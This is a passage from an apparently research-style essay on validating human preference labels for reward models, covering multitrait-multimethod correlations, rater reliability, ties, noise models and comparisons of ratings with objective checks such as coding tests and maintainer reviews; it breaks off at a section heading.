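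Correctness does not pass, and its verdict is "discrimination not shown". Rated correctness correlates 0.42 with the answer match and 0.44 with the constraint checker, so it tracks constraint following as closely as correctness. The difference is −0.02, with a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.08. The correlation with the answer match might still be higher by 0.08, and the developer would need about 2,000 pairs to halve the standard error. The constraint ratings are not clearly distinct from rated correctness either. The constraint checker correlates 0.48 with the constraint ratings and 0.44 with rated correctness, a difference of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.03.

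The ratings of correctness and constraint following correlate 0.62 with each other, while the two checks correlate only 0.15. This could be a halo effect, or raters may simply count an ignored instruction as an error. A regression on both checks gives some indication. The standardised weight of the answer match in rated correctness is

(0.42 − 0.44 × 0.15) / (1 − 0.15²) = 0.36

and the weight of the constraint checker, by the same calculation, is 0.39. For rated constraint following, the constraint checker has a weight of 0.45 and the answer match only 0.18. Constraint following therefore affects the correctness ratings more than the reverse. That fits the second explanation somewhat better, because a general impression would probably have affected both ratings, though it could also have depended mainly on constraint following.

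Correcting for unreliability does not rescue the ratings. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.70 for rated correctness, 0.95 for the answer match and 0.98 for the constraint checker. A deterministic program gives the same result twice, so for a check these figures would have to come from something like the agreement between two halves of a test set. The corrected correlations are

0.42 / √(0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.52 and 0.44 / √(0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 0.53

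Rated correctness appears in both correlations, so correcting for its low reliability raises both by the same factor and cannot change their order. Correctness would come out ahead only if the answer match were noisier, with a reliability below about 0.89.

The remaining criterion is that correlations among traits follow the same pattern within and across methods. The example meets it, although it fails elsewhere. Correctness and constraint following correlate most, and correctness and concision least, in the ratings, in the checks and in both sets of correlations across methods. With only three traits, this is weak evidence, and the gap between 0.38 and 0.35 in the ratings is within the margin of error.

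### Statistical traps in pairwise data

Binary votes lower correlations. If two graded judgments correlate 0.50 and follow a normal distribution, recording only the sign of one reduces the correlation to about 0.40, and recording only the sign of both reduces it to about 0.33. A matrix that mixes pass/fail checks with word counts will therefore understate some correlations more than others. Graded judgments, such as the six strengths of preference that HelpSteer2 annotators chose among, avoid part of this loss. A statistician can also estimate the correlation between the underlying graded judgments, but must assume a particular distribution to do so.

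Pairs on which a check ties carry little information about that check. Suppose raters must choose a winner on correctness for every pair, the answer match separates the two responses in a share q of the pairs, and raters agree with it in a share p of those. By the formula for correlations from products,

correlation = √q × (2p − 1)

If the answer match separates 30% of pairs and raters agree with it on 90% of those, the correlation is 0.44. If a constraint checker separates 80% of pairs and raters agree with it on 80% of those, the correlation is 0.54. Correctness has the lower validity value, even though raters do better on it, because the answer match separates fewer pairs.

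Ties could even explain the verdict in the invented example. If the correctness ratings were forced choices, and the answer match separated 40% of pairs and the constraint checker 70%, then the correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 would correspond to agreement on 83% and 76% of the separated pairs. The attenuation formula does not correct for this, because two correct responses really are equal in correctness. The developer should let raters answer "no difference" and report, beside the matrix, each check's share of ties and its agreement with the ratings on the remaining pairs.

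Dropping the tied pairs changes the population. In the 30% example, it would raise the correlation from 0.44 to 0.80 without any improvement in the raters. The higher figure would apply only to pairs with one right and one wrong answer, but the reward model will also learn from pairs in which both answers are right. Keeping only pairs on which several checks differ would leave a smaller and less typical set. If the developer kept only pairs in which the correct response broke the constraint, the two checks would correlate −1 by construction. It is better to collect extra pairs on which the checks differ, then weight the results back to the natural proportions.

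Labels may already have gone through a similar selection. NVIDIA removed 10% of HelpSteer2 tasks because annotators' preferences were too far apart, and excluded another 22% of samples from training because the preferences averaged about zero. The remaining pairs are presumably easier to judge.

Traits can also differ in how much they vary, which Campbell and Fiske considered a more serious hazard than a sample that is equally narrow on every trait. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), responses had an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation about half that for correctness. Coherence correlated 0.50 with helpfulness, compared with 0.63 in the original HelpSteer data, where responses were less uniformly coherent. Wang and colleagues think the narrower distribution probably caused the drop, so raters may still care about coherence as much as before.

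Repeated prompts and raters make pairs dependent on one another. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs but only 5,323 different prompts and 227 annotators. As a rough guide, if ten raters judge 50 pairs each and the relevant scores correlate at 0.05 within a rater, 500 pairs carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. The standard errors in the invented example would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.07, and adding pairs from the same ten raters could reduce them only to a limit. Anand derived the equivalent limit for benchmarks with an AI judge, where adding questions cannot remove a single judge's idiosyncratic bias toward particular systems.

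The usual remedy is to resample whole raters and whole prompts instead of single pairs. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this with 20,000 random draws from the MultiPref data in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, their study of how separate criteria determine an overall verdict. They could not do the same for HUMAINE, a larger collection of human comparisons, because it has no participant identifiers. A developer who commissions new labels should therefore ask the vendor to record who made each judgment.

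Observing the same participants repeatedly can also alter the correlations. *EviDial* (2026), on automated depression assessment, contains a matrix of nine symptoms and five protocols based on such repeated observations. Correlations between different symptoms under the same protocol averaged 0.31, but −0.07 after the researchers subtracted each participant's average. Much of the 0.31 evidently came from differences between participants that affected many symptoms at once. The negative value should be interpreted cautiously, because subtracting an average itself pushes correlations in the negative direction. In preference data, taking differences within a pair already removes the prompt's effect. Raters may still use the scale differently, and one who favours extreme scores will have more influence on every correlation that involves ratings. Dividing each rater's scores by their typical size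 prevents this.

### Relating the overall vote to the separate qualities

Developers train reward models on the overall vote, so the separate qualities matter only insofar as they explain it. A model of the same form as Bradley and Terry's can connect them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_c × c + w_f × f + w_k × k)

Here c, f and k are the difference scores for a pair, and the developer estimates the three weights from the votes. Fitting the model to the ratings shows which perceived qualities are associated with winning, and fitting it to the checks shows which measured qualities are. In the invented example, the weights on the checks would be easier to estimate because the checks are nearly uncorrelated, while two of the ratings correlate 0.62.

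NVIDIA researchers have published a simple version with human ratings. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in rated helpfulness. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness correlated 0.94 with correctness but only 0.08 with the number of characters. These figures suggest that annotators valued correctness and that length did not influence them. But the same people rated helpfulness and correctness, so their general impression of each response may have produced part of the 0.94 correlation.

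Chen and colleagues fitted a version with text measures to PRISM's overall ratings, which run from 1 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, and in similarity to the prompt with 3.69 more, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer. Model identity and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve text measures raised this to 25.6%. The same weights correctly predicted which of two responses from one model a participant would prefer for 54.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These measures therefore did not capture most of what participants responded to.

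Pan and colleagues tested how much the match between quality judgments and overall votes depends on who rates the qualities. They applied a fixed rule to MultiPref that a response wins if it is better on at least one quality and worse on none. When the rule used each annotator's own quality judgments, its result differed from that annotator's overall vote on 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it used the average judgments of the other three annotators, its result differed from the same vote on 28.8% of those comparisons. A single other annotator's judgments produced a similar gap, so averaging was not the cause.

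The 0.6% could be this low because the vote follows from the separate qualities, or because annotators first decided which response they liked and then marked it as better on everything. The 28.8% could reflect the same habit or real differences of opinion about the qualities. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by collecting votes from one group of raters and quality ratings from another. The votes would also be closer to ordinary preference labels than those in HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each response on five qualities before voting, which may have changed their votes. Within the second group, the same rater should still judge all the qualities of a pair, because a halo effect would otherwise be hard to detect.

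Raters show most directly how they trade one quality against another when the qualities conflict. When one response is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one, any positive weights predict the same winner, so the pair helps to estimate the weights only through how often such a response wins. In HUMAINE, one response had such an advantage in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons on four qualities. Pan and colleagues then gave each quality between 20% and 40% of the total weight, which also predicted a winner when three qualities favored one response and the fourth favored the other. The prediction disagreed with the vote in 3.9% of these additional conflicts that had a clear winner, compared with 0.9% of the comparisons without a conflict. The sample should therefore include many conflicts, such as a correct but long-winded response paired with a short, wrong one.

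### Uses of the matrix on language models themselves

Several recent papers apply Campbell and Fiske's ideas to language models, but they compare models, texts or metrics, whereas this design compares pairs of responses. Contreras tested whether 25 models' questionnaire answers matched their behaviour, and found that the answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the same traits. In the same study, human ratings of verbosity correlated 0.44 across models with word counts measured by a program. That shows some agreement about which models are wordy, but a rater could recognise a wordy model and still overlook length when choosing between two answers.

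*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automatic methods of inferring psychological traits from text. The correlation between the two methods' scores for the same trait averaged 0.06, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper interprets the low correlations between traits as a sign that neither method systematically confuses them. But two sets of random numbers would give the same pattern, so these low correlations mean little unless the methods also agree on the same trait. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) uses the matrix to classify nine metrics of model behaviour, treating different ways of altering a prompt as the methods. Its framework explicitly excludes arithmetic and executable code, the areas where objective checks are easiest to find.

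### Data that could fill the matrix

Existing datasets contain most of the necessary parts, but none of those below has both separate human judgments of a pair and objective checks of the same qualities.

| Dataset | Human judgments | Missing part |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference | Five qualities for each response, then an overall vote | Checks of correctness; NVIDIA filtered out coding prompts |
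| HelpSteer3-Preference | Overall vote with a short written reason | Ratings of separate qualities |
| MultiPref | Comparisons on three qualities and overall | Objective checks |
| HUMAINE | Comparisons on four qualities and overall | Objective checks and participant identifiers |
| PRISM | Overall rating of each response; seven qualities for the chosen one | Quality ratings of the other responses |
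| TradeoffBench | None | All human judgments |

HelpSteer3-Preference may be the most useful starting point for realistic prompts. It has 8,857 pairs on code and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A developer could write unit tests or reference answers for some of these pairs and ask new raters to rate each quality separately. The written reasons for the original votes are a poor substitute for these ratings, because an annotator who mentions only correctness may not have judged the two responses equally concise.

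TradeoffBench, which Pan and colleagues built to test AI judges, has the opposite gap because it lacks human ratings. A program has checked every response for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the presence of a required word. These criteria conflict on 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs. Adding human ratings of the same pairs would complete a matrix at little cost. But the tasks are short exercises such as addition and unit conversion, and most raters would probably judge their correctness well. A good result would therefore be weak evidence about how raters judge a long proof or program.

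## Whether preference labels are stable enough to validate

The invented example assumed a reliability of 0.70 for rated correctness. A developer has to measure the actual reliability before interpreting any correlation with a check, because inconsistent ratings cannot correlate strongly with anything else. According to the attenuation formula, the highest correlation a rating can have with an error-free measure is the square root of the rating's reliability.

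### Asking the same person again

Preference datasets rarely contain repeated judgments by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information, did collect them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

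For a choice between two options, a repeat rate of 68% corresponds to a test-retest correlation of 2 × 0.68 − 1, or 0.36. If errors on the two occasions are independent, the labels' correlation with an error-free check can be at most √0.36, or 0.60, and no fixed rule could match more than about 80% of the labels.

With 75 comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which apparently counted as a change. Whether personal information improves an answer is largely a matter of taste, so judgments of correctness may be more stable.

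Some judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pairs in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But on a five-point preference scale, a one-point change could turn a slight preference into a tie.

### Different scores for the same content

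Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should ask whether annotators have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked for instability in PRISM, where participants scored responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used an automatic similarity measure to find near-duplicate items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

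Annotators may have had good reason for some of the differences in both counts. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts were the same but the responses differed. No PluriHarms annotator rated the same prompt twice, and the 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts. Four of those pairs differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The researchers expected annotators to rate the second as more harmful. By their classification, about 106 of the 240 large differences were in the expected direction.

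The three pairs that differ only in wording are better evidence. Annotators' two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of 281 observations. The rate was 5.0% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average rating was 79.6 for one wording of the reactor request and 64.7 for the other, so the wording affected the group as a whole.

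Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same prompt and response from the same model. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | What the score reflects | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
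| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about Kanye West as a role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

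Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the types by hand. They coded each case for its kind of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different standards of quality conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then judged the type from all of these together, without a fixed formula. They classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They take the strong link between content and type as support for their categories, but their coding partly produced that link, because they treated generic content as a sign of a non-attitude. They also classed as a non-attitude a case in which someone scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and then 15, though a careless mistake would have produced the same scores.

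The researchers selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of those inconsistencies, and their share among all labels is unknown. That share may be lower in a matrix of preference data, which uses prompts with checkable answers and so leaves out greetings and most contested questions.

The researchers also measured how consistently each annotator rated harm within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of the person's ratings in that theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators, those below the median ratio, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix instead gives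 counts of changed verdicts, which were 17 when panels included only the more consistent half and 11 when they included only the less consistent half.

This ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt 100 has no variance on that theme, while one who distinguishes a request for help from a request for a method may have a high ratio. Filtering by the ratio could therefore remove the more discerning annotators. People who give the top rating to everything in a theme also look consistent, which might explain part of the 13.2-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

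### Disagreement between annotators

Researchers more often measure agreement between people, usually with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* reports weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, while Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. The HelpSteer2 figure includes contested annotations that NVIDIA left out of its release. If NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer3 similarly before calculating agreement, that filtering would explain part of the gap.

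Pooled judgments can be stable even when single ones are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, split its labels into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each. The reliability was 0.966 in one condition and 0.975 in the other. A standard formula relates the two levels:

reliability of an average of k labels = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

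Here r is the reliability of one label. If we take MultiPref's 0.268 as a rough value for r, an average of four labels would have a reliability of 0.59, and an average of 100 labels would reach 0.97. Pooled results can therefore be highly reliable even when individual labels are very noisy, but reward models usually learn from only one or a few labels per pair.

Annotators favoured opposite responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference. *Diverging Preferences* examines a sample of these disagreements from each dataset and identifies ten causes, several of which could apply to one pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. The figures were 20% and 32% for formatting, 20% and 22% for unclear prompts, and 14% and 24% for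 errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

An objective check can show which annotator was right when they disagree because one of them missed a wrong answer. It can't do this when they disagree about how much detail an answer needs, and both labels may then be valid records of what each person wanted.

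The evidence that annotators disagree because of taste is indirect, however. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the examples, and when three of them coded new pairs independently, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.59). Even a large difference in length between two responses may not be the reason annotators disagreed. One judgment per person also can't show whether a preference is stable. If people disagreed with themselves as often as with each other, that inconsistency would be enough to explain the disagreement without differences in taste. Testing this requires repeated judgments from several people on the same pairs.

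Repeating a question also cannot show whether annotators interpret it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently while measuring something different. Asking about separate, defined qualities, as the matrix requires, reduces this risk.

### How the question and the conditions change the answer

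Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, independently, choices between pairs of the same responses. They then checked whether the response with the higher score was also the one people chose. In 500 comparisons by human annotators, the two methods agreed only 40.6% of the time.

Most of the conflicts involved ties. In 45.0% of comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% they gave opposite winners. When both gave a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. Some of this conflict is probably ordinary unreliability. In the same study, a fourth annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. The researchers would have needed to repeat each form of the question with the same people to isolate the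 effect of the form.

The form of the question also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses to a prompt. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference model, training on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for scores. The reversal is small, but the clear advantage of training on choices disappeared. Scoring and choosing are different methods in Campbell and Fiske's terms, so high reliability for separate scores does not establish that the pairwise labels used to train a reward model are reliable.

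People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 participants to choose between AI responses and then justify each choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that a written justification is poor evidence of why someone made a choice. It does not show that participants would choose differently if asked again, because the page never displayed the two responses side by side.

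A rater's working conditions could similarly affect the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing work may change what raters reward, which they call a rater state shift. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer response A to response B, but only 40% of strained raters do. If strained raters supply 70% of the labels, A wins 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 46% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the 46% estimate more precise.

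This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, but report no experiment on raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. Their pilot would look for strongly validating emotional language in the outputs of public models, but they do not claim to infer those models' training histories. A positive result would be weak evidence about raters, because other parts of training could produce the same style. A developer could test the idea more directly by giving raters the same pairs early and late in a shift, or by seeing whether their agreement with objective checks declines over the day.

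### Stable judgments can still be biased

The clearest evidence that stability does not guarantee validity comes from AI judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 language models as judges in March and April 2026. It measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. It also repeated judgments for 16 of the models at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

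Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, so a test of repetition alone would rank it first. But it also had the largest position bias, 0.192, favouring one position by roughly 69% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. These were the only two models with a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10, so high reliability does not generally come with high bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, had a reliability of 0.977 and a bias of only 0.038.

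Raw agreement with human labels can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 84.8% of the human labels on the benchmark MT-Bench, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.489. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. With three equally common labels, 84.8% agreement would give a kappa of (0.848 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.77. Their raw figure excludes pairs that humans called ties, and the kappa apparently includes them, so disagreement about ties probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

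Some reliability statistics depend little on the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct marks. The judge mismarked 4.7% of the items, but KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was almost the same for its marks (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231).

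KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a 4.7% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.01 when the answers were about equally good and 0.68 when their quality varied widely. With only one judge and one set of instructions, KR-20 cannot separate the judge's errors from the properties of the answers. Separating them requires known correct marks or several versions of the judge or its instructions.

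Human labels have an advantage here if several people judge each pair, but their reliability still depends on the sample. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 among nine people who rated 300 responses. The raters may have been unusually careful, or the responses may have differed so much that almost anyone would have ranked them the same way. A developer who tests reliability on obviously good and bad answers would overestimate it for the close pairs that make up much of a preference dataset. The repeated pairs should therefore be a random sample of the pairs used for training.

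### Whether noise models can absorb the inconsistency

One reply to these findings is that reward models already allow for noise, and that developers can use richer models if necessary. For random mistakes, the reply is largely right. Suppose raters would choose a response with probability p but record the wrong choice at a rate e. The observed probability is then

e + (1 − 2e) × p

With p = 0.90 and e = 0.20, the result is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.0, but the better response still has the higher score. As long as e is below 0.5 and the same for every pair, enough labels will recover the correct order.

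Wu tested this by swapping labels in a public dataset and training reward models on it. Swapping 10% of labels at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors on close pairs had a larger effect than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the model's ranking of the two responses changed in 40% of comparisons, against 23% when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs. The test on close pairs probably overstates the effect of real inconsistency, because a person who cannot decide between two responses would choose each about half the time instead of always picking the worse one.

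*Diverging Preferences* tests a model that predicts both a response's average reward and how much annotators' judgments of it vary. On MultiPref, it predicted individual choices about as accurately as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at finding pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Given one such pair and one without strong disagreement, it identified the contested pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. However, its estimate of variation does not show whether annotators have different tastes or just change their minds.

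Ghafouri and colleagues respond that their four types need different treatment, and that a single noise distribution would obscure the distinction between a weak preference and none. A model with separate terms for each rater and each occasion could recover part of that distinction, but only if the data include repeated judgments. It could not detect an influence that affects all raters equally. In the example of strained raters, the labels would look like ordinary evidence that 46% of people prefer response A. To detect that influence, the developer would have to vary the conditions or compare the labels with an independent measure.

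Repeating judgments is fairly cheap. At $0.50 per label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels would add 500 judgments and $250. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is too few to rank annotators. If an annotator's true rate of giving the same label again is 68%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Pooling all 500 repeats would reduce the standard error to about 2 points if they were independent, which is precise enough to estimate the reliability of the whole dataset.

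## Agreement between preference labels and objective checks, and errors in the checks

Once developers know how reliable their labels are, they can compare the labels with an objective check. Researchers who study work and teaching have made similar comparisons for decades and still disagree about what the results mean.

### Ratings of employees and teachers

In a 1995 meta-analysis of employee performance, Bommer and colleagues found that subjective ratings correlated about 0.39 with objective measures such as sales, after correction for measurement error. They concluded that the two were not interchangeable. The correlation was higher when the rating and the objective measure covered the same aspect of the job.

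Supervisors may be poor judges, but the objective measures may also be incomplete. A sales total leaves out help given to colleagues, and it depends partly on the territory. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) calls this the criterion problem. Psychologists can validate a hiring test against a measure of later job performance, but they generally have no further standard for validating that measure.

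Some studies compare ratings and productivity indirectly, by testing whether the same measure predicts both. Hoffman, Nathan and Holden (1991) found that a combination of five ability tests predicted supervisors' ratings and objective productivity about equally well among 212 maintenance, mechanic and field service workers. This is weak evidence that ratings and productivity agree. If the combined test score correlated 0.30 with each, their correlation with each other could still be anything from −0.82 to 1.

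Student evaluations of teaching allow a better-controlled comparison. Many university courses have several sections with different instructors but the same final exam. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, a section's average rating should correlate with its average exam score. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined such studies, found an average correlation of 0.43, and concluded that students were fairly good at telling which teachers they had learned from. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, gathered 97 such studies and reached the opposite conclusion.

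The average correlation in the 97 studies was 0.23, but small studies inflated it. With only five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Two early studies of introductory psychology, each with five sections, reported correlations of 0.89 and −0.80, while the largest study, with 190 sections, reported 0.04. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.12.

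The exam scores also needed adjusting, because students usually choose their own sections and able students raise a section's average whoever teaches it. In the 34 studies that adjusted for prior knowledge or ability, the average correlation was 0.16, or −0.06 after the correction for small studies. The −0.06 is uncertain because two statistical tests disagreed about whether those studies showed small-study bias. Without that correction, the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32, still well below Cohen's estimate.

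Uttl and colleagues suggest that universities focused on learning may want to stop using student ratings to measure teaching effectiveness. Defenders of the ratings argue that students are uniquely placed to judge their own experience of a course, while critics reply that the ratings mainly measure satisfaction. Both could be right, and the ratings would then validly measure something other than learning. Similarly, a developer may want to know how satisfied users are with an answer, even if satisfaction is a poor guide to correctness.

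### What raters can verify

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early comparison of quality ratings with error checks for language models. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, mostly written by models, for overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group checked each text for ten types of error. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on a measure that corrects for chance) than about factual errors (0.64), which take more work to find.

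Raters may have missed the factual errors, or they may have noticed them but cared more about other things. A second experiment supports the first explanation. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer in a cautious or an authoritative style, then annotated 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers. Crowdworkers also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Ratings of overall quality correlated 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness.

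The researchers' annotations are not an objective check, and the researchers concede that their annotations were not strictly unbiased. But general strictness would not explain why the gap between them and the crowdworkers changed with the style of the answer. Factors other than style could also influence the crowdworkers' judgments of fact. In the first experiment, the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in a response when the researchers had paired it with the wrong prompt, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms.

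Some answers are too hard for almost any rater to judge. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. A rater who compared two answers to such a problem for a few minutes could judge little more than how convincing each one looked.

A single agreement figure depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose raters choose the correct response in 95% of pairs they can verify and 60% of pairs they cannot. The overall rate is 88% if 80% of the pairs are verifiable, but 67% if 20% are. A developer who relies on a pooled figure from mostly easy prompts would overestimate how often the labels are correct on hard ones. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this error, and a developer can form the groups in advance by asking whether a typical rater could confirm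 the answer in the time allowed.

### Correct code that reviewers still reject

Expert reviewers can verify more, but they also apply standards that tests leave out. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), an experiment by the AI evaluation organisation METR, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems taken from real projects. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

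After adjusting for noise in the reviews, METR estimates that maintainers would accept only about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but could still have been correct. Maintainers said others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. In those cases, either the tests missed an error or the maintainer was mistaken.

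The adjustment matters because maintainers are inconsistent. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact accepted, without saying which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% becomes 34/68, or 50%. The calculation assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the estimated share of good ones would be

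(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41

With only 47 human patches, the 68% could itself be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

The maintainers' reviews were not fully independent of the tests either. Maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated tools, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. This probably made them less suspicious of errors, but they still rejected many patches. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may satisfy maintainers more often.

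*SWE-IF* (2025) examined user preferences instead of maintainers' decisions. Across 31 language models, it found that test results combined with a measure of instruction following predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. The instructions concerned non-functional properties of code that a program could check. Both studies suggest that people judge code on correctness and other qualities, some of which a program can also measure. But a correlation across models does not show how people choose between two answers to the same prompt.

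Another approach is to build the reviewers' standards into the check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that grades patches on whether a maintainer would accept them. In the original version, maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for 150 tasks and decided which failures should block acceptance. Cognition released a second version in October 2026.

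One FrontierCode task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same as if it had used the function for every line, so the patch would pass a test of the output. The patch fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest. Language models apply some of FrontierCode's criteria, such as readability, so FrontierCode is only partly an objective check.

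### How often the checks are wrong

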